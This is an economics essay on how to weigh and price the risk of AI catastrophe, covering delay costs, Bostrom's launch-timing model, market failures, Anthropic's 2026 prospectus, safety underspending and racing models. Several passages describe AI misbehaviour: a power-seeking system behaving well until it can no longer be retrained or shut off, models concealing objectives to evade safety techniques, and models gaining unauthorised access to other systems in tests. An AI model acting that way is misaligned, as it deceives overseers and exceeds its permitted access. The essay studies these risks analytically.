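Some safety measures take time as well as money. If safe AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, then during a year's delay those people would die, about 0.7% of everyone alive. If only living people count, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If 10^16 future lives count equally, a reduction of 6 in a billion is enough.

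This assumes that AI would prevent every death in every country from the day of its release, including deaths from accidents and old age, so it gives an upper bound on the number of deaths from delay. New treatments need trials and factories, and if AI prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, the threshold would be 0.07 points. The calculation also treats each of those deaths as equal to a death in the catastrophe, but most people who die in a given year are old. If they would otherwise have lived another 15 years on average, compared with 40 for the average person alive, counting years of life instead of deaths would by itself lower the threshold to a little under 0.3 points.

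Delay would also cost income, but this matters less. If a year's delay cost the world a full year of current output, the threshold would rise from 0.7 to about 0.9 points, with each life valued at $10 million.

Even a threshold of 0.7 percentage points can rule out a lot of delay. If the total risk is 5%, as Carlsmith estimated in 2021, a one-year delay has to remove about a seventh of it to be worthwhile for living people. If the total risk is below 0.7%, no delay of a year or more can be worthwhile for them on these assumptions.

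### Bostrom's case for launching soon

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, as opposed to never, then increases life expectancy if

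(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any p below 97%.

The 97% depends heavily on how much people value extra centuries. If they discount later years at 3%, the figure falls to 44%. Without discounting, it falls to 33% if AI adds only 20 years to each life. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, although it would leave their average remaining lifespan unchanged.

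Launching now or never isn't the real choice anyway, so he then allows people to wait while safety improves. If the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, his formula implies that living people should launch once it has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait only eight months and launch at a risk of almost 19%.

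However, this model greatly overstates how many people die during the wait. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. At 0.75%, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years and a 6% risk at launch. The wait should be slightly shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. So even someone who cares only about living people could support a long delay if safety keeps improving.

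In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after a dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. This favours building the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret programmes or to less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He also expects living people to disagree, because the old and the sick have less time to wait.

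In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he adds in an introductory note that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk. That is a large omission for anyone deciding what to do, but it makes the paper useful for working out what follows if only living people count.

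Counting future people doesn't always mean waiting for near-perfect safety. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of deploying AI against the other extinction risks that accumulate while we wait. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also concludes that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even greater risks.

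### Whether faster growth is worth the risk

AI could also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. Society chooses how many years to run it before shutting it off.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. Jones sets the value of a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Running AI for another year adds 0.1 to this figure and puts 1% of the total at risk, so society should stop after T years, when

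0.01 × (6 + 0.1T) = 0.1

This gives T = 40. By then people are about 55 times richer, and there has been a 1-in-3 chance that everyone would die.

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, extra money loses its value much faster. Houlden (2024) explains in a summary of *The AI Dilemma* that wellbeing then starts at 6 but can never exceed 7. Society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Even unlimited wealth arriving at once would justify a risk of only 1 in 7.

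Jones finds that large risks become acceptable again if AI also reduces mortality, and Bostrom's argument relies on the same benefit. Extra wealth adds less to a person's life the richer they already are, but another decade in good health may be worth almost as much as the one before. The case for accepting high risks on behalf of living people therefore depends far more on AI's medical benefits than on its economic ones.

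Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, leave out these medical benefits. They compare a world without an AI takeover, where the economy grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI takes over and the economy grows by 30% a year unless the AI immediately kills everyone. At a 3% discount rate, a planner acting for humanity would accept a 45% risk of extinction under log utility (a risk aversion of 1). That falls to 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

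The 0.28% depends heavily on how much people are assumed to consume today. The paper's figures imply that they consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which leaves them almost nothing to gain from getting richer. If they consume only 100 times what they need, the same calculation gives about 6%, which is still well below 45% but above Carlsmith's 5%. On these assumptions, living people might reasonably accept or refuse a 5% risk, depending on how far above subsistence one thinks they are.

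Growiec and Prettner also count an endless future, but a 3% discount rate gives most of the weight to the next few decades. Under log utility, lowering the rate makes the planner less cautious. At 0.2%, the planner would accept an 88% risk of immediate extinction, because the distant future would be so much richer if humanity survived. Giving weight to the future therefore leads to caution only if we care mostly about people existing and living decent lives, rather than about how rich they become.

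Growiec and Prettner find that if society is going to build the AI anyway, then even under log utility the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove a 1% risk of extinction at takeover and a further 1% risk fifty years later.

### Waiting in order to learn

These calculations mostly assume that people know the risk. If they don't, delay can be valuable because it gives them time to find out. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman made this argument in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). According to Jones's summary, delaying adoption can be the best policy if the harm is irreversible. Society can adopt a technology slowly while learning how harmful it is, and speed up if it proves less harmful than feared.

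Suppose a new system is worth $10 billion a year to living people for ten years if it is harmless, but there is a 10% chance that it will cause $500 billion of irreversible damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of $40 billion (90% of $100 billion, minus 10% of $500 billion). If a year of small trials would reveal whether it is harmless, waiting has an expected value of $81 billion (90% of the $90 billion from the remaining nine years). Waiting is therefore better, even though releasing the system now also has a positive expected value.

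This works only if the trials are informative, and a misaligned system might behave well during a trial and badly afterwards. Bostrom models safety tests that can identify a clearly terrible system but usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even these tests improve the outcome on average in his model, because developers can launch sooner when tests go well and wait longer when they don't.

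### The benefits developers do not collect

Other people bear most of the harm from a risky release, but they also receive most of the benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the US economy had captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. The rest went mostly to consumers. If the same share applied to the $100 billion release discussed earlier, the system would be worth about $4.5 trillion to society, and living people would break even at a risk of about 55 in a million.

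Suppose the government charged the developer for the full expected harm to living people but did nothing about the benefits. The developer would still earn only $100 billion, so it would cancel any release with a risk above 1.2 in a million. The charge would therefore stop releases with risks between 1.2 and 55 in a million, which would be good for living people, including the earlier release with a risk of 50 in a million. Living people would refuse that release if the $100 billion were all they gained.

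This is a good objection to charging for harm alone, but it applies only to fairly low risks. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss to living people is $82 trillion, far more than the $4.5 trillion of benefits. Also, the 2.2% is an average for the whole economy, and nobody knows the figure for advanced AI. If a rival would release a similar system six months later, the first developer should get credit for only six months of benefits. A government could also pay for the benefits separately, perhaps through research grants or prizes, and keep charging for the risk.

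### When it matters whom one counts

If safety costs only money, counting future people rarely changes whether it is worth buying. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $82 trillion to people alive today if each life is valued at $10 million, and $16 trillion at $2 million. Counting future people would justify spending more, but people alive today should already be willing to pay for almost any safety programme that works.

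Measures that do little for living people are an exception. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges that would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. Most people alive today would never get into one, so cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley think governments should still fund refuges, up to the amount living people are willing to pay out of concern for the future.

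Whether future people count also matters for releases with low risks. A release worth $4.5 trillion justifies a 10-in-a-million risk of extinction if only living people count, but not if 10^16 future lives get full weight, unless holding the release back is about as dangerous as going ahead.

The disagreement is largest over long delays. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If a safe system would prevent all deaths, the best time to launch for living people is after about 11 years. If 10^16 future lives count equally and waiting brings no other dangers, the best time is after about 140 years, when almost everyone alive today would be dead.

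Other dangers shorten that wait considerably. Ord's estimate of a 3% risk from engineered pandemics over a century is about 0.03% a year. If safe AI would end that risk, a year's delay helps future people only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.03 percentage points, and the launch should come after about 40 years. Living people benefit only if the reduction is more than 0.7 points, so a year's delay that reduces the risk by between 0.03 and 0.7 points would help future people but not living people. That range is narrower if AI would prevent only some deaths.

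Finally, the harm could come after everyone now alive has died. With a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would accept an AI system certain to cause human extinction if it took at least 196 years to do so. Such an extinction would harm nobody alive today unless they lived far longer than people do now, so a charge based only on harm to the living would give a developer almost no reason to prevent it.

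## Why markets do not price harm to future people

In other markets, people at risk sometimes pay companies to be careful, and investors mark down companies that endanger the future. Neither does much about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and many of the reasons would apply even if everyone at risk were already alive. If either did enough to prevent one, governments would not need to charge developers for the risk.

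### Why nobody buys a developer's restraint

Coase's argument for bargaining requires that the parties know who they are dealing with, the law is clear about who holds the disputed right, bargaining costs are low, and someone can enforce the deal. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a noisy bakery, which can settle with its neighbours by giving them free bread. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, there are too many residents to negotiate with, and a government has to step in. If it pollutes the whole world, no single government can solve the problem.

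Suppose the $100 billion release discussed earlier carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction. The company's own expected loss is $1 billion, so it should accept any offer above $99 billion to hold the system back. Everyone alive could fund that offer by paying about $12 each. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding the risk is worth $10,000 to each person. Even at $107,000, the average value for low-income countries, it is worth $107. Leaving aside what users would gain from the system, a deal exists that makes everybody better off.

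The parties are easy to identify, since they include everyone alive. But while the mill and the fishery's filter gets bought whichever side starts with the right, here the deal fails either way. If the company has a right to release the system, people have to raise the $99 billion, and each of them has a reason to leave it to the others, because one person's $12 won't change the outcome whether everyone else pays or nobody does. Paying would also encourage other companies to announce dangerous systems in the hope of a similar offer. If people instead have a right not to be exposed, the company needs 8.2 billion consents, and any one person can hold out for a large share of the profit.

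Enforcement is also difficult, because the people paying would have to check that the company wasn't running the system in secret. A commenter on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* raises the deeper problem that property rights last only as long as the governments that enforce them. An AI system that overthrew those governments could take everything, and a contract to prevent this would depend on courts the system could destroy.

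People not yet born cannot bargain over harm done to them. Nobody can identify them, they have no settled rights, no amount of effort could bring them into a negotiation, and they cannot hold anyone to a promise. Leigh said in a University of Tasmania lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, that their interests affect policy only through the values of people now alive. A guardian could speak for them but would have no money to offer, because future people have not earned it yet.

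Developers could bargain with each other more easily, since there are only a few of them. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, which competition law would normally forbid, but concedes that the companies might become too powerful. Another commenter objects that each company would gain by breaking the agreement. Even if every company kept to it, they would have a financial reason to avoid only the harm they expected to suffer themselves.

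### What the retiring farmer gets right

Markets do protect some things for later generations, through asset prices. Suppose a farm earns $50,000 a year and buyers discount later earnings at 5%, so it sells for $1 million. A builder offers the retiring farmer $180,000 for the topsoil. Losing it would reduce the farm's earnings by $10,000 a year forever and cut the sale price by $200,000, so the farmer refuses, even though he will never plant another crop. The buyer cares about the soil in distant years partly because he can sell the farm to somebody else who cares about it.

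The essay on Adam Smith makes the same point about a homeowner who plans to sell this year but still repairs a roof that would fail in ten years. American politicians, by contrast, put off fixing the country's benefit programmes because somebody else will be in office when the costs come due. Companies therefore have reason to look beyond the next quarter. An AI company is worth $1 trillion because investors expect decades of profits, and even a selfish 80-year-old shareholder loses money today if those profits become less likely.

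But profits in the distant future make up very little of a share price. If the $1 trillion company's profits stay level and investors discount them at 5%, profits after the first 50 years account for $87 billion of its value, those after the first 100 years for $7.6 billion, and those after the first 500 years for about $25.

The price also reflects only what owners expect to receive. Someone born in 2200 affects it only to the extent that the company could profit from serving them. Spreading ownership more widely doesn't solve this. If a single fund owned $500 trillion of assets, roughly all the household wealth in the world, it would break even on the $100 billion release at a risk of 1 in 5,000. That threshold is much stricter than the company's 10%, but still about 160 times the risk at which living people would break even.

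The farmer also controls what happens to his soil, but not whether an AI company causes a catastrophe. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI rises to 1% a year. Buyers will then discount the farm's earnings at about 6% instead of 5%, because each later year is less likely to arrive. The farm is now worth about $833,000, and selling the topsoil lowers its price by only $167,000, so the farmer takes the builder's $180,000. The risk created by the developer leads him to sell soil he would otherwise have kept, and the developer isn't charged for that loss either.

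AI companies are exposed to each other in the same way. In its 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any advanced AI system could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that hurt its business, even if its own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Shareholders in a careful developer therefore pay for its caution and can still lose money because of a rival's mistake.

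### Why traders cannot profit from predicting extinction

Share prices often contain information that most investors lack, because a trader who spots a problem early can make money from it. This fails for extinction. No sensible buyer would pay anything for a contract that pays $100 if humanity is extinct by 2030, because nobody would be left to collect. Anyone could sell it without fear of having to pay out, so its price would be close to zero whether the risk was 1% or 90%. Betting that an AI company's shares will fall has the same problem, because the bet pays out when money has become useless.

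Someone who expects extinction can gain from betting on it only by getting the money beforehand. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation. If Yudkowsky otherwise discounts future money at 2% a year, the terms suit him only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by 2030 is above 35%.

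Anyone who expects the end of the world could also borrow from a bank now and spend the money, expecting never to repay it. But banks lend only so much without collateral, and people who turn out to be wrong still have to repay. The gain is also limited to a few years of higher spending. These obstacles keep well-informed pessimists from moving prices very far.

A trader can profit if other investors become frightened before the catastrophe. He can bet against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise, and close the bet while there is still time to enjoy the profit. But he is betting on what other people will soon believe. If the catastrophe comes without warning, he gets nothing for having predicted it.

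### What interest rates can and cannot show

If enough people did expect transformative AI, they would borrow more and save less, and this should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this argument in a 2024 working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. By transformative AI, they mean AI that either raises economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. In simplified form, they add a term to Ramsey's formula:

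r = ρ + m + ηg

Here m is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose a lender would normally accept 2%, but there is a 5% chance that everybody will die within the year. The lender now needs about 7.4% to get the same average return (1.02 divided by 0.95 is 1.074). The growth term raises the interest rate because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. If η is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 percentage points to the rate.

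Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared growth with real interest rates, including yields on inflation-protected government bonds. They found that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. Long-term rates were low, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI of either kind in the next few decades. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a similar argument and extends it to shares. If investors expected transformative AI to go well, companies that own or supply it should gain value, and companies it could replace should lose value.

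This is fairly good evidence that investors did not expect a dramatic change very soon. It is much weaker evidence about moderate risks, because these barely affect interest rates. The table gives the extra yearly interest a lender would need to make up for each of several extinction risks.

| Risk of extinction | Length of the loan | Extra yearly interest needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, from a single release | 30 years | 0.003 percentage points |
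| 5% by 2070 | 44 years | 0.12 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.1 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 years | 2.3 percentage points |

The second row uses Carlsmith's 2021 estimate and treats all of it as extinction. Nobody could detect a 0.12-point effect in the data, because the real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to about 2.5% in 2025, driven largely by central banks and government borrowing. A release with a 1-in-1,000 risk is about 800 times too dangerous for living people, but its effect on the interest rate of a 30-year loan is far smaller than an ordinary day's movement in the bond market.

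AI could also lower interest rates. A worker who expects to lose his job to AI has a reason to save more. If most of the gains go to a few owners of AI companies, other people may expect little growth in their own incomes. And because both good and bad outcomes raise rates in the model, a high rate would not show which one investors expected.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance had become less likely. If each release had convinced them that transformative AI was closer, yields would have risen. However, the evidence covers only a few releases, and bond prices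 respond to a lot of other news.

Even an interest rate that perfectly reflected the risk from AI would not internalise the harm, because borrowers would pay according to how much they borrow instead of how much danger they create. If the risk added one point to every interest rate, a family with a new mortgage would pay the extra point just as an AI developer would.

### What Anthropic told its investors

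Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering in October 2026. In it, the company described concerns that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if they were "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company as adding that such concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants".

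Anthropic is therefore reporting a concern, and the quoted passages give no probability for it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

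*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus and runs to nearly 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. It also says that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It warns that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

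Companies have to disclose such risks so that investors can decide whether to invest, an investment strategist told Boston 25 News. Disclosure also makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them. Both purposes concern people who buy the shares, but those who read the warning and decide not to buy face the same risk of extinction.

Investors also have little financial reason to pay less for an AI company's shares because of the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance that lawsuits or new laws will wipe out the company while the rest of the economy carries on. A buyer could avoid that loss by holding other shares, so he will pay about 1% less. If the 1% chance is instead that everybody dies, the other shares would become worthless too. He may save less overall, but he has no reason to prefer a different company. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and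 its bonds perform identically if it kills everyone. A warning of a moderate disaster in a prospectus can therefore lower the share price more than a warning of extinction.

Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. They closed at just over $97, Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. This rise does not show how investors judged existential risk. The warning had been public for more than three weeks when the company set the offer price, so the $83 should already have reflected any effect it had. The rise also has several possible explanations. Investors may not have believed the warning, or they may have believed it and known that selling the shares would not save them.

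The $1.5 trillion is a generous estimate of what shareholders stood to lose at the offer price. If everyone died, the loss to people alive today, valued at $10 million a life, would be about 55,000 times as large.

Outside shareholders could not force Anthropic to be more careful. According to thezvi, the founders collectively hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Their control could help future people, because the founders can accept lower profits without outside shareholders' approval. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. If he keeps that promise, it will be because of the founders' values, not because the share price makes them pay for the risk. The company tells investors that its success depends largely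 on building the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than safety measures.

### Whether future people could pay for prevention

Future people cannot pay for anything today, but living people can pass costs on to them. The philosopher John Broome made this argument about climate change in his 2012 book *Climate Matters*. People alive now could cut emissions and compensate themselves by leaving later generations less of other things, such as buildings and machinery. Later generations would still be better off overall because they would inherit a better climate. Broome and the economist Duncan Foley later proposed a World Climate Bank that would issue long-term bonds to pay for the transition.

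A government could finance AI safety in the same way. If it borrowed $100 billion at 3% and repaid nothing for 30 years, it would then owe $243 billion. The engineers who work on safety would still have to leave other work today. The cost would reach later generations because savers would buy the government's bonds instead of financing houses and factories. Those generations would inherit fewer houses and factories, and some of their members would pay taxes that go to the bondholders.

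If everyone dies anyway, the bondholders lose their money, but the safety work has already been done. Lenders may ask for extra interest to cover the risk of extinction. If that risk is 5% by 2070, they would need an extra 0.12 percentage points, which is only about $120 million a year on a $100 billion loan. If people survive but lose control to an AI system, they could in principle still pay taxes, but the system might not honour the bonds.

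If humanity avoids the catastrophe, later people owe the debt whether or not the programme helped. They had no say in how much their ancestors borrowed, and living people have an incentive to borrow in the name of the future and spend the money on themselves. Borrowing can compensate people today for higher taxes, but not for dying of a disease that an earlier AI release would have cured. This limit matters because the interests of living and future people differ most over long delays in releasing AI.

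A more basic limitation of borrowing to fund safety research is that the developer pays nothing. When fishers pay a mill to install a filter, the mill's owner has to give up polluting to get the money. Government borrowing passes the bill to later generations and puts no such condition on the developer. The research may reduce the danger, but a developer can still profit from a reckless release.

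Later funders could also reward people who helped prevent a catastrophe. An investor might pay for a safety project now in the hope that a foundation or government will buy the credit for it decades later. Suppose the project costs $10 million, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will pay $100 million for the credit in 25 years. At a 3% discount rate, the expected reward is worth about $14 million today, so the investor goes ahead.

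A reward to be paid by future people depends much more on how the future goes than debt does. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to pay it, and after a loss of control there may be nobody with the freedom or money to do so. Even if things go well, later people will have no obligation to pay, and they will already have received the benefit. A government could make a binding promise now on behalf of later taxpayers, but it would also have to decide now what counts as success.

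It is hard to decide whom to reward for preventing a catastrophe, because a catastrophe that never happened leaves little evidence of who prevented it. A good reward has to depend on a project's actual contribution. Paying $100 million to every safety project if humanity survives would give each one little reason to do its work well. If a project raised the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, its backers' expected income would rise by only $1 million, since they would probably have collected the prize anyway. Records of tests and design decisions might show a project's contribution in some cases, for example if it found a dangerous flaw before release.

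Rewards paid after the event can also encourage gambling. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Ofer and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt raised this problem with markets that sell credit for good works. Suppose a company releases a system with a 90% chance of curing many diseases and a 10% chance of killing everyone. If it succeeds, grateful funders pay the company $1 billion, and if it fails, the company pays nothing. The company's expected reward is $900 million, even though living people should refuse the gamble. To avoid this, funders would have to judge the release by the risk that was apparent beforehand and refuse to pay for a good result that came from luck.

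## How unpriced harm weakens the incentive to prevent power-seeking failures

Since neither customers nor investors charge a developer for most of the harm a catastrophe would do, the developer has reason to weigh only its own losses when it decides how much to spend on safety. Economists usually model such a choice by assuming that a company keeps the sum of two costs as low as possible:

x + p(x) · L

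Here x is spending on safety, p(x) is the remaining risk of catastrophe, and L is the loss the company would bear. The company keeps spending as long as another dollar lowers its expected loss by more than a dollar.

### How much safety a developer buys

Suppose the risk starts at 1% and each $1 billion of spending removes 63% of the remaining risk (p(x) = 1% × e^(−x), with x in billions of dollars). The first billion cuts the risk to 0.37% and the second to 0.14%. A company that would lose $1 trillion from a failure stops spending at $2.3 billion, when the risk is 0.1%, because another billion would lower its expected loss by only $630 million.

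The table compares this with what the company would spend if it also bore other people's losses. It uses the earlier figures of $82 quadrillion for everyone now alive and $10^23 for 10^16 future lives.

| Losses the company bears | Best safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | $2.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Those of living people | $13.6 billion | about 1 in 80 million |
| Those of living and future people | $27.6 billion | 1 in 10^14 |

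The company therefore underspends on safety by $11.3 billion, about 1% of its own value. Spending that money would reduce the expected loss to living people by about $82 trillion. Counting future people doubles the budget again, adding $14 billion, but living people would gain less than $1 billion from that extra spending.

The gap grows if safety costs more. If it takes $10 billion to remove 63% of the risk, the first dollar the company spends on safety barely pays for itself, so it spends nothing and leaves the risk at 1%. The best budget for living people is $113 billion, which leaves a risk of about 1 in 8 million.

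Each tenfold cut in risk may also cost more than the last. Suppose the first costs $9 billion, the second $90 billion and the third $900 billion. The company would then spend $2.2 billion and leave a risk of 0.3%, while living people would want it to spend about $900 billion. Even that would leave a risk of 11 in a million, so the release would have to be worth about $1.8 trillion to cover both the spending and the remaining danger. If future people count fully, the best budget is $1 quadrillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, so the company should hold the system back until somebody finds a cheaper way to make it safe.

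Nobody knows which of these versions is closest to the truth for AI. The first is probably too optimistic, because researchers can't yet buy a known reduction in the risk of a power-seeking failure at any price.

### Why hidden faults get less attention

A company also has more immediate faults to fix. If its AI system deletes customers' files, the customers complain and cancel their subscriptions, and some may sue. These faults happen often and are easy to trace to the company, so it soon learns what they cost. This pressure works only if customers are well informed, and buyers of AI rarely are. Askell and colleagues add that if a company misjudges its own product, it will also spend too little on fixing it.

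A power-seeking system may provide very little of this information. If it understands that people would retrain it or switch it off for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. Its record with customers could look as good as that of a system with the intended goals, and people might not be able to recover from the first serious harm it causes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can lead workers to neglect the rest. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of this argue that teachers will drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. In the model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and a bigger reward for one task draws attention away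 from the others. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when the employer can measure part of the work very well.

Suppose an AI company has 100 safety researchers. Each one who works on visible faults saves the company $2 million a year, and each one who looks for hidden power-seeking cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion. That cut is worth $1,000 to the company and $82 million to living people. The company will assign all 100 researchers to visible faults, although everyone else would prefer that they all look for hidden power-seeking. Larger fines for visible faults would strengthen the company's incentive to keep them there.

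The example exaggerates the conflict, because a company can hire more people and some work helps with both problems. A tool that reads a model's reasoning to catch it cheating on a test might also catch it planning something more harmful. The conflict is most serious when skilled researchers and computing power are scarce. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest giving the two kinds of work to different people, so that those who look for hidden faults don't lose pay for neglecting visible ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer who cannot measure a task well can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the task. An AI developer might do this by reserving a fixed share of its computing power for safety research.

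### How racing makes the problem worse

The analysis so far assumes that the company has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety level is highest finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

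If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, then each of the n teams chooses

s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five.

The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, so these percentages aren't forecasts. They do show that teams will cut corners even when nothing could be worse for them than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider making the team that causes a disaster pay for it, but such a penalty is easy to add to the model. If the penalty is as large as the prize, the five teams' risk falls from 80% to 30%. Somebody would have to collect the penalty before the disaster, for example as a deposit before release.

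More information can increase the danger. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. In the last case, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a team that is only slightly ahead takes few precautions.

Askell and colleagues are less sure that finishing first matters so much. A company that enters a market later can learn from the first company's mistakes, and in many industries entering later has been better than entering first. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case companies would keep racing as long as they stayed close to each other.

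Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that two rivals can each prefer to deploy a dangerous system first, even though both would suffer from a disaster. Suppose the system costs $100 billion to deploy and earns the first to deploy it $500 billion if it is safe. It has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each rival $10 trillion. The first to deploy expects to lose $650 billion (90% of $500 billion, minus 10% of $10 trillion, minus $100 billion). The other expects to lose $1 trillion, because it shares the disaster and gets no prize. Each is therefore $350 billion better off deploying first than letting the other do so.

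Raising the cost of the disaster to $100 trillion doesn't change that margin, because it adds the same expected loss to both sides. Tan says the size of a shared disaster therefore has no effect on the decision to deploy. He uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which rivals deploy even though they expect a loss. In this example the region runs from $111 billion to $1.2 trillion, and a more costly disaster widens it.

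Tan's argument depends on the assumption that if one rival holds back, the other will deploy. If both hold back, there is no disaster, and each loses nothing instead of $650 billion. A company should then deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to do so. With a $100 trillion disaster, that threshold rises to 96.5%. A larger shared disaster can therefore make companies more cautious, if each has some reason to trust the other to hold back.

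For this reason, monitoring a rival may matter more than knowing the exact size of the disaster. Tan thinks that monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, when a company could see that its rival was years away. Near the end, it could increase that pressure, because a company that saw its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system first. Sharing the prize would reduce that temptation. If the loser were guaranteed 40% of the $500 billion, neither company would gain by going first.

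A company may also race because it thinks it is safer than its rivals. Suppose its own system would carry a 10% risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and its rival's a 15% risk. Beating the rival then saves the company an expected $500 billion on top of any prize. Tan calls this saving the "saviour premium". Unlike the other incentives in this section, it grows when a company cares about the rest of the world. If the company counts the $82 quadrillion at stake for living people, the premium is about $4 quadrillion. An altruistic company that wrongly believes it is the safest could therefore do more damage than a selfish one.

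### Developers' own lives, staff and reputations

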